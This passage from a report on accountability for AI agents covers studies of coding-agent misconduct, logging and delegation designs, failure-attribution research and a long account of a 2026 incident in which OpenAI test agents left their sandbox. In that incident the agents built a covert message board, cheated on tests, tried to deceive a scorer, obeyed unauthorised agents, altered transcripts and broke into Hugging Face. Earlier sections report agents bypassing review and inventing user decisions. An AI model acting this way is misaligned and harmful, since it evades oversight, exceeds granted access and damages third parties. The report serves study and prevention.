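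Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched for two kinds of misconduct, evading review and overstating success. Severe cases of each occurred in about 2 percent of public *SWE-chat* sessions. In sessions from Transluce's own staff, the rates were 0.0 and 0.1 percent. One user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases in the study, possibly because that user's sessions contained unusually explicit rules about review, so the agents had more rules to break.

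Two of the cases show how an agent can corrupt the records that accountability relies on. In one, an agent removed the requirement for a reviewer's approval, merged its own code into the main version and then restored the requirement. Anyone who later checked only the settings would have found the requirement in place. In the other, an agent used a broken tool to ask its user questions, and the tool returned sixteen blank answers. The agent invented answers and saved them in a file as the user's decisions. If the user hadn't noticed, the file would have wrongly attributed a dozen product decisions to them.

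| Source | Sessions examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, manual approval | Flagged, from accounts that share data | Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested | 6.3% |
| Anthropic, auto mode | Flagged, from accounts that share data | Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested | 2.4% |
| OpenAI, reported by IT Brief UK | Nearly all internal coding runs over five months | Moderate alerts, including those from deliberate tests | About 1,000 in tens of millions |
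| Transluce, public sessions | Published by programmers | Severe evasion of review | 1.9% |
| Transluce, internal sessions | Its own staff's | Severe evasion of review | 0.0% |
| Tang and colleagues | Published by programmers | Damage that was hard to reverse and drew a complaint | 11 cases in 20,574 sessions |

The rates range from one in sixteen to fewer than one in 10,000, mostly because the researchers chose different sessions and counted different things. These differences are not evidence that OpenAI's agents are safer than Anthropic's. The two Transluce figures differ widely even though they come from the same graders and definition, so a company cannot use either as an estimate for its own agents. The three public studies are also not fully independent, since all of them use *SWE-chat* data.

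### What a provider cannot see

Suppose the manufacturer's invoice assistant uses one company's model to read emails and another's to make payments, so neither provider sees the whole job. The second provider may see a request for a $4,200 payment, but not the bank's decision to hold it, a clerk's check that afternoon, or the supplier's complaint three weeks later that no money had arrived. Its log could make the system look more dangerous than it was if somebody stopped the payment, or safer if nobody did.

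A coding session that adds a security flaw can also look like a complete success in the log until somebody exploits the flaw. Baumann and colleagues scanned the code from the sessions they studied and found 0.47 new security flaws per thousand lines where agents had written nearly everything, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, and an automated scanner can raise false alarms.

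Researchers can study agents across vendors by counting the tools that developers publish for them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 public tools that use the Model Context Protocol. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of use involving tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27 to 65 percent, as estimated from downloads. This suggests that agents are gaining more power to act, whichever company supplies the model. But downloads do not show whether an agent called the tool, what permissions the agent had or whether anything went wrong.

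Stein also found that software development accounted for 90 percent of downloads, and the session logs here come almost entirely from coding tools. Programmers can usually test an agent's work before they use it and restore an earlier version if it fails. A finance department often can't test a payment first or reverse it afterwards, so low rates of lasting damage in coding are weak evidence of how much lasting damage an invoice assistant would do. The manufacturer can measure that risk better than any provider, because it can compare the assistant's log with its own bank statements and its suppliers' complaints.

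## Tracing an outcome to an agent, an instruction and a person

The manufacturer can find an improper payment by comparing its bank statements with the invoice assistant's log. To trace it, the manufacturer needs a log that links the payment to the agent that made it, the text that prompted it and the person who allowed it.

### What an adequate log contains

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records 220 failed runs of three agent systems in enough detail for developers to find the faults. The record of each run includes the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design. For each step, it includes the acting agent's name, everything the agent received, its output and, where available, the raw results of its tool calls. A company that also wants to hold people accountable needs to add the person, the permission and the approval.

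| What to record | Example for one payment | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and version | Invoice assistant, version 12, with its model and instructions | Which software acted, and whether it has changed since |
| Person it acted for | A named clerk | Who set the task |
| Permission used | Pay invoices up to $5,000, granted by the head of accounts until December | Whether the agent had authority, and from whom |
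| Content that prompted the act | The supplier's email and the purchase order | Whether an outsider's text influenced the payment |
| Memories read | A note on billing dates, with its source | Whether an earlier session influenced it |
| Messages received | Another agent's summary of the email | What that agent added or left out |
| Approval | The clerk's name, the time and the exact text on the screen | What the approver could have noticed |
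| Effect | $4,200 sent, as confirmed by the bank | What actually happened |

Chen and colleagues measured how much agents' inputs help in tracing a failure by having an AI investigator search the records for its cause. With the full record, the investigator identified the responsible agent in 66 percent of cases and the exact step in 30 percent. Without the text that each agent had received, these rates fell to 56 and 19 percent. Removing the information about the run as a whole lowered them further, to 54 and 17 percent. A company that logs only what its agents write and do would find it harder to locate an error.

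The log must also be stored where the agents cannot change it, because an altered transcript can mislead any investigator. Altered transcripts were a concern in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

If the invoice assistant borrows the clerk's login, the bank records the assistant's payments under her name, even those made while she is on holiday, and she cannot use the records to clear herself. She could also make a bad payment herself and blame the assistant. If several agents share one company account, the bank cannot tell which of them acted or for whom.

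*AI Identity* (2026) traces these problems to the OAuth 2.0 standard, which assumes a human user. Companies that apply it to agents without changes end up either letting an agent reuse a person's access token, a digital pass, or giving the agent a fixed key with overly broad access. An "on-behalf-of" token avoids this: the agent presents its own credential along with the user's token and receives a new token that names the agent and the user separately. The bank can then record that the invoice assistant acted for the clerk. However, no widely used token format carries a verifiable record of a longer chain of delegation, so the bank might not learn that a third agent was involved.

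Letting an agent use a person's login can also cause errors. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that signs in to a patient portal with a doctor's own login. The portal gives it the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can read only text. It produces a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the login had identified the user as a text-only agent, the portal could have requested that a person review the video.

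### How to record, narrow and revoke a delegation

South and colleagues propose three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its limitations. The user signs the third, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether the user has revoked it. The delegation token can also include an address for audit records.

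In the invoice case, the clerk would log in, register the assistant with the company's identity provider and sign a token that lets it pay invoices until Friday. The bank would check both identities, the signature and the limits before accepting a payment.

Someone still has to turn "pay the usual invoices" into a rule that software can enforce. South and colleagues suggest that a model draft the rule and the user correct and approve it. They prefer to limit the resources an agent can use, such as folders and accounts, because a company can list these more easily than every task it might attempt.

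Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object that a token's contents stay fixed once somebody has issued it, and that each further handover requires another token nested inside the last. The two Huawei researchers instead keep all delegations in a central graph, a live map of who has delegated to whom. An agent may open a file only if it meets two conditions:

- A chain of valid delegations leads back to a person who may open the file.
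- The agent has an active session in the part of the organization to which the file belongs.

Each delegation can carry its own limits, such as an expiry time, a maximum number of further handovers or a requirement that several people approve it.

Suppose the head of accounts may read the supplier folder and delegates this access to the invoice assistant until 6 p.m. The assistant passes it on to an agent that reads invoices. When the reading agent opens a file at 5 p.m., the graph shows a chain from the head of accounts through the assistant to the reading agent. If the head of accounts withdraws the first delegation at 5:30, both agents fail their next check, and nobody has to find the second delegation. As with Wei and Xiong's grants, instructions hidden in an invoice could not widen the reading agent's authority.

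Ibrahim and Li prove that any access their system grants to an agent meets both conditions. Someone with the right permission must therefore have delegated to the agent, but that person may not have made the current request. Suppose the assistant works for both the head of accounts, who may read payroll files, and the clerk, who may not. While the assistant has an active session in the payroll area for the head of accounts, the rule as stated could also let it open a payroll file for the clerk. A company could prevent this by giving the assistant a separate identity for each user. The log should also record which chain of delegation each check relied on.

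In tests on artificial data with up to about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took less than 7 milliseconds. But revocation works only if every tool checks the graph before it acts.

An agent's authority should sometimes shrink even though nobody has revoked it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes tying authority to current evidence that the agent is working under the conditions in which it was tested. The system records each state of the agent's authority as a numbered epoch. In Shajari's example, a trading agent's order is authorized under epoch 41 and waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which starts epoch 42. The system rejects the old order when it reaches the front of the queue, and the agent must seek authorization again.

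The manufacturer could use the same method if it found errors in its supplier records while payments were waiting. An agent's authority can recover when the evidence improves, but it never exceeds the ceiling a person has set. An investigator can also use the epoch number to identify the limits in force when the agent acted. Shajari has tested the system only in simulated trading. A company would have to decide which evidence should reduce an agent's authority, and by how much.

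### Responsibility along the chain

A record of delegations does not establish who is responsible for a failure several handovers away. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) applies a rule familiar from subcontracting. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, B must check C's work and send A a signed report. If C's mistake causes a loss, A holds B liable, and B seeks compensation from C.

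The user cannot be expected to check every agent in a long chain. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose "liability firebreaks", fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person to renew its authority. They also warn against adding a person who has no meaningful control over the outcome merely to absorb the blame.

This scheme makes the most sense when the agents belong to different companies with contracts between them. An agent cannot pay damages, so its acceptance of liability is worth something only if a company, an insurer or a deposit backs it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring a deposit before work starts. In the manufacturer's case, however, one company owns all the agents, so a contract between two of them would only move the loss from one of its budgets to another. The firebreak is still useful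 there because it requires a named person to renew an agent's authority before the agent continues.

B's signed report may also be false, like the reports of finished work in the live laboratory.

### An error at step 3 that surfaces at step 9

In an invented example, a manufacturer pays invoice 118 from its packaging supplier on Monday. On Thursday the supplier sends the same bill again as invoice 131, with a corrected tax number.

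| Step | Who acts | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk | Asks the agents to pay the new invoices |
| 2 | Reading agent | Opens an email saying that invoice 131 replaces invoice 118 |
| 3 | Reading agent | Records invoice 131 as a new bill for $4,200 |
| 4 | Matching agent | Finds a purchase order for the same amount |
| 5 | Checking agent | Searches past payments for number 131 and finds no duplicate |
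| 6 | Clerk | Approves $4,200 to the account on file |
| 7 | Payment agent | Sends the money |
| 8 | Forecasting agent | Lowers the cash forecast |
| 9 | Reconciliation agent | Reports that the company has paid $8,400 for a $4,200 order |

The payment agent sent the money, but the error began earlier. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for tracing such errors. It starts from the visible failure and works backward, listing the earlier steps whose information contributed to it, then goes through those steps to find where the information went wrong. Here the email at step 2 was correct, the reading agent dropped the word "replaces" at step 3, and the later agents passed the error on.

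Finally, a model judges whether correcting a suspected step would have prevented the failure. Correcting step 3 would have done so, because the checking agent would have known to look for invoice 118. Correcting step 5 would have worked too, for example if the agent had searched by purchase order.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success. When there are several, they choose the earliest, which is step 3 here. Chen and colleagues would choose step 5 in the same log, because their definition attributes a failure to the checker if its job was to catch the error and it missed the chance.

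The example also shows why logs should include inputs. Without the supplier's email, step 3 would look like a normal entry for a new bill, and an investigator would probably stop at step 5.

### How well software finds the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues ran the first large test of automated attribution. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents that used tools such as web browsers to answer practical questions. Three experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. The labeling took about 84 hours in total, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their first labels.

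GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then tried to find the same agent and step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it step by step until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once found the agent most often, in 53.5 percent of cases on average. Reading step by step found the exact step most often, but only in 14.2 percent of cases. Random guessing would have found the step in about 12 percent of cases, averaged over the two kinds of system in the test. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact step.

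Later methods are much more accurate. Liao and colleagues' method, also using GPT-4o, identified the responsible agent in 74.1 percent of failures and the step in 32.8 percent on the 58 logs from a hand-designed system. On the 126 shorter logs from automatically generated systems, the rates were 66.7 and 50.0 percent. Across all 184 logs, the rates were about 69 percent for agents and 45 percent for steps. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports similar overall rates, 72.3 and 50.0 percent, for a method that removes irrelevant parts of a log before a model reads it.

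A method may get part of such a score because errors tend to occur at particular steps. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that on the generated systems, always naming the first step as the error is right 15.9 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues' best result on those systems, about 25 percent, was not clearly better than this. Six of the ten published results that the paper checked were clearly better, including the 51.6 percent scored by a method called RAFFLES.

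The highest scores come from tests with artificial errors. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a small program to recognize faulty steps from their wording. It found the exact step in 90.9 percent of runs into which researchers had inserted an error, but in only 27.1 percent of the natural failures that Chen and colleagues had collected. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that the benchmark with inserted errors, Who&When Pro, contains cues that can reveal the answer. A company buying an attribution tool should therefore ask how it performs on natural failures.

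Most of these tests used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models may do better, but not necessarily, since three open models newer than GPT-4o did worse than it with Liao and colleagues' method.

Correcting a suspected mistake and rerunning the system can help identify the step that went wrong, but in Chen and colleagues' tests this raised accuracy only from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. The manufacturer would also have to rerun the system in a test environment, or it might pay the supplier a third time.

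At these error rates, the tools can suggest where a person should look first, but a company should not discipline anyone based on the tools' output alone. The tools are more reliable when their results are combined across many failures. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the agent that most often caused failures in the hand-built system, which would help a company decide what to repair.

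### Privacy and storage

The inputs needed to trace a failure also contain much of the private data. A full log of the invoice assistant would include suppliers' bank details, customers' complaints and perhaps information about a colleague's medical leave. The experiments on communication between agents showed that private data often ends up in logs even when the task does not need it.

The record of approvals can protect a clerk from blame by showing that she faced two hundred requests in one day, but a manager could also use it to monitor how fast she works.

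An organization can reduce the exposure by sharing less of the log. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a trusted service could hold the raw records and give others only anonymized or pseudonymized reports. They also describe cryptographic proofs, which can show that a computation ran correctly without revealing the data but take extra time and computing power. Such a proof could show that the checking agent had searched for invoice 131, but not that it should have searched for 118.

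South and colleagues recommend credentials that disclose only the facts a service needs. The bank might learn that an authorized employee is responsible for a payment without learning her name. The manufacturer would then have to keep its own record linking the payment to her name, or nobody could trace the payment to a person.

Deleting old records also protects privacy but can destroy evidence. A poisoned memory note may cause a loss months after the email that planted it, and an auditor may not find a duplicate payment until the end of the year. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of the agent, person, permission and effect for years, and the full text for less time with tighter access. Where the law requires companies to keep logs, it may set a minimum period.

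The storage that logs need depends mostly on how a company saves the agent's inputs. An agent usually rereads its earlier work at every step, so saving each input in full stores the same text many times. If each of 59 steps adds 1,000 tokens, full copies come to 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 59), or 1.77 million tokens. At about four bytes per token, that is 7 megabytes per session. Saving only the new text at each step takes about 0.24 megabytes. For 10,000 sessions a day, the totals are roughly 70 gigabytes and 2.4 gigabytes. The smaller log contains the same information, provided it also records any text that the software removed or summarized.

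Reading the logs may cost more than storing them. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on the hand-built system, reading the whole log at once identified the step that caused a failure 4.4 percent of the time. Combining two of their methods raised this to 12.3 percent but used almost nine times as many tokens.

### From cause to blame

Experts who study the same log often disagree about what went wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked the steps they thought had led to failures. Of the marked steps, only 16.2 percent were marked by all three annotators, and 56.1 percent were marked by just one. A company that relies on a single investigator, human or automated, may therefore get an answer that another would dispute.

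Blame for the duplicate payment is even harder to assign, because agents made both of the errors that could have been decisive. A provider supplied the model that dropped an important word in step 3, and the head of accounts chose the check in step 5, which compares only invoice numbers. The clerk approved the payment, but she could not have noticed the duplicate if her screen showed only an amount and a familiar account.

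The case against the head of accounts would be much stronger if a supplier's reissued invoice had caused the same problem last year and somebody had reported it. A runtime log would not contain that warning, so the company also needs records of who owns each agent, who chose its checks and what problems those people had already been told about.

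## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated research environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the most fully documented case of agents doing harm together, because both companies and an outside team published accounts.

The agents were taking internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. The main test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the company left out the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products so that it could measure the models' maximum capabilities. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release accounted for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol,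 which customers can use with the safeguards on, was also involved.

The incident therefore helps show what agents can do with a channel nobody planned and how a large company handles early warnings, but it is weak evidence of how often an invoice assistant would attack anything.

### May to early July: notes in a package repository

The research environment included a package repository, a store from which agents could install software without going online. On May 12, during a training run, an agent needed a file it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the repository: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own. They could do this without exploiting a security flaw because the shared login OpenAI had given them for installing packages also let them write files.

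By May 26, agents had used a flaw in the repository to reach the internet, partly using information in the notes. At about the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access.

On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the repository. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the repository as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The agents generated so much traffic that the repository failed on July 4. OpenAI then discovered the break-in, rebuilt the repository, removed the shared login and reported the flaw to the software's maker, JFrog. The rebuild also erased the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports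 that OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

### July 8 to 13: a new board and the intrusion

On July 8, agents reached the internet again and started new message boards in the rebuilt repository. The busiest board began that evening, when an agent stuck on its task asked for help. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on that board within three hours. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

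OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them used the board, and by July 13 they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. On July 10, one agent found Hugging Face logins that their owners had exposed online, and posted them for the others. Early on July 11, the same agent obtained internal files from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Within 13 hours, agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters, which are groups of linked servers.

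About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that were active on the board during this phase, over 90 percent joined quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly. That percentage covers only agents that had already found the board, often because they were stuck and looking for a way to cheat. If the "tens of thousands" of agents launched numbered at least 20,000, no more than 3.5 percent of them attacked Hugging Face. It is unclear how the rest would have behaved if they had found the board.

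At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on July 13. By then, according to OpenAI, agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, downloaded four private code repositories and taken a private file from a user's account. Agents also attacked OpenAI's systems, and on July 19 they gained full control of a research cluster.

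### Impossible tasks and a check that did not exist

ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs could not be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI also found that agents that reasoned more were more likely to use the board.

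Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without using the intended flaw. Submitting these flags would have been enough to pass. However, the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of their search for information about it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, this work did not improve their scores.

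Earlier training had probably encouraged this behavior. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. OpenAI's later review found that agents probed their surroundings for such shortcuts more and more often during one of the training runs that produced the main model.

### How agents came to work for one another

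About ten hours after the main board began, the agent that had started it passed its notes to another agent with the same task and far more computing budget left. Wijk and colleagues call this agent PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of its name. PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that began with PHASEONE[big], either directly or through other agents.

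PHASEONE[big] also had some agents recruit others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks. One agent with a large remaining budget worried about giving up its chance to pass, but then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, although PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments once it was under way. Stopping PHASEONE[big], the most active organizer, on July 10 might therefore not have prevented the attack. Activity fell after the attack's coordinators stopped on July 12, but many other agents stopped at the same moment, so the fall does not show how much the coordinators mattered.

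OpenAI lists four causes of the incident: cheating, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorized communication, and agents' adoption of one another's goals. In one case of goal adoption, an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued, although the second had no authority to give it. The controlled experiments on trust between agents had found a similar weakness.

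Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The reasons overlap:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or logins | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
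| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most agents expected the attack to help with their own tasks, and instructions from others were a smaller reason for taking part. The agents also had similar goals from the start. About 95 percent of those in the attack ran on the same model, and nearly all had a task from the same test.

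Some agents refused, including one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face, reasoned that this was "clearly unethical" and concluded, "We won't." Agents also rejected a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset through a system they had hijacked. But Wijk and colleagues found that such reservations very rarely limited what the agents did, even when they recognized that the attack was outside their task.

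### What each property contributed

**Autonomy** gave the agents time to find the board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be highly persistent and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do. Many agents ran for days without a person approving their steps. An agent that stopped when its task looked impossible would have had little reason to search the repository.

**Records left for later agents** had much the same effect as persistent memory, because notes, tools and passwords stayed available after the agent that posted them had stopped. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left and used them to regain administrator access to the repository.

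The rebuild on July 6 erased every message, but it did not prevent a new board. OpenAI reports that the agents behind the new board came from a model it had trained while the old board existed, so the habit of looking for such a channel could survive in the model. This matters most to companies that train models, since an invoice assistant does not normally learn from its work in this way.

The agents' **permissions** looked harmless at first. The main board required only the minimal access they had for installing packages. But the repository could reach the internet, and the agents could not do so directly. They got it to send requests for them, which made it a confused deputy. The exposed logins then gave the agents access that nobody at OpenAI had granted.

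**Communication** let agents combine separate discoveries. One found the logins, another found a way to run commands, and others spread through Hugging Face's systems. A shared folder that 1,200 agents can read and write creates about 1.4 million possible routes from one agent to another (1,200 × 1,199). Parisel's method for checking groups of agents would treat such a folder as a meeting point only if the company had recorded that agents could write to it.

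Nobody has rerun the incident with one property removed, so the relative importance of the properties is unknown. After the incident, OpenAI did test the effect of the missing safeguards. In preliminary experiments, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. OpenAI built this test itself, but such a large difference suggests that the setup mattered a great deal, as well as the model.

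### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board. They estimate that this covered just over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13.

No team could have read so much text in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These AI readers made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third reported that an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies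 by the AI readers but could not rule them out.

The totals of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages come mostly from simple searches for the board's name and the agents' message format, so they are more reliable than the findings about motives, which depend on the AI readers' judgment. Agents had also altered parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently in small tests.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The investigation did not cover the agents' training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information. The investigators state that, except where their report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

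The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

### How the published accounts differ

Hugging Face was the first to disclose the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company said that a system of AI agents had carried out the attack but that it did not know which model they used. To examine a log of more than 17,000 events, its staff first tried commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model the company could run on its own computers.

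OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, while investigating an alert on its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face logins among files its agents had stored on another service and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled the logins, which is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

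Attributing the intrusion took a week from the day Hugging Face cut off the agents, even though both companies had extensive logs. Hugging Face had records of what the intruders did, but OpenAI had the records that could identify the agents responsible. An intrusion that crosses company boundaries may be impossible to trace until someone compares the companies' records.

| Account | What it covers | What remained open |
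|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 | The intrusion, as seen from its own servers | Who ran the agents |
| OpenAI, July 21 | Its models' part in the attack, with preliminary findings | Activity before July |
| Wijk and colleagues, August 26 | Agents' messages and reasoning, mostly from July 7 to 13 | Training, safeguards and OpenAI's response |
| OpenAI's technical report, August 26 | Events from April to July, and planned remedies | The exact instructions the agents received |

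In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, according to METR and Redwood, the main reason was to learn how the scorer worked so that the agents could trick it. OpenAI's technical report still describes agents looking for solutions online, although its summary also discusses their attempts to satisfy the scorer. METR and Redwood's finding has better support because it draws on the reasoning of many agents, but the two motives often overlapped.

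The difference matters for prevention because a company can hide test answers from agents trying to steal them, but agents trying to deceive a check may interfere with the records that investigators and auditors rely on.

OpenAI's first disclosure did not mention the message board or the events of May and June. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that executives at other AI companies wanted more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions. OpenAI described the earlier events at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. Its August 26 report goes back further, to a file that agents wrote to the repository on April 20.

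That report also describes agents using exposed logins on May 26 to create a repository and a relay for web traffic on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the intrusion in July. The independent team could not check this because the period it examined did not include May. Several researchers told the team that the models involved had tended to build improvised message boards since at least May, which supports OpenAI's account of when the behavior began.

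Wijk and colleagues report that the agents' instructions clearly limited them to one intended flaw in the target program. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt and did not answer a question about it. Seeing the wording would help outsiders judge whether the agents had a clear way to report that a task was impossible.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools found | What happened next |
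|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board |
| June 27 | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the board | On-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | Agents had gained administrator control of the repository | OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests two days later |
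| July 19 | Unusual activity involving the repository's accounts | OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |

People at OpenAI had noticed the board twice before the outage, so the failure was not simply a lack of monitoring. On July 5 and 6, the company fixed the software flaw it had found, but it did not address the behavior that had led agents to that flaw, because the leaders in charge did not realize that agents were cooperating. OpenAI accepts that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

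OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents but did not run those monitors on these tests. It now says that its current system, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. However, OpenAI improved its methods for finding this kind of behavior after it knew what had happened, so the incident is not a fair test of how well they detect something new. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders identified the cause, but the test continued.

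### Remedies

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25 and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up the model. It removed the package repository from the affected research environment. High-risk agents now run in more isolated sandboxes, without direct or indirect access to the open internet. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for its newest models, and the largest planned run of that kind was still on hold on August 26.

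Other changes concern how staff respond to alerts. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. New rules will define who must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve its restart. On July 19, agents gained control of the research cluster and read 956 stored secrets after the alert but before the first shutdowns.

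OpenAI is also training models to report a broken task and stop, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them. Reporting broken tasks and stopping would help an ordinary company too. If an invoice has no matching purchase order, the invoice assistant should be able to return it to the clerk without counting this as a failure.

Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen logins and advised its users to change theirs. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defenses and to release the attack's details. OpenAI published its technical report a month later and gave Hugging Face access to its program for security professionals.

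### Who has to answer

In the invoice case, a user, an owner, a deployer and a provider might each blame another, but in this incident OpenAI filled all four roles. The agents exploited mistakes by others, including JFrog, Hugging Face and the people who had exposed their logins. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the safeguards and restarted the work after the July 5 break-in. It has said that the incident "should never have occurred".

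Responsibility within OpenAI is less clear. The on-call staff made the June 27 decision, but they may not have known what another team had seen in May. Whoever approved the July 7 restart did not know what the on-call staff had learned. In its report, OpenAI does not name the people who made these decisions or say whether any of them faced consequences. The company says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

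The only formal legal step in the two companies' accounts is that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the law on hacking by AI is still unclear because the offense depends on a person acting knowingly. OpenAI's staff knew by June 27 that agents in the test were using an improvised channel and probing the network, but that is different from knowing that agents would attack Hugging Face. OpenAI reports that it learned of the attack only after it was over.

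## Other incidents and surveys of organizations

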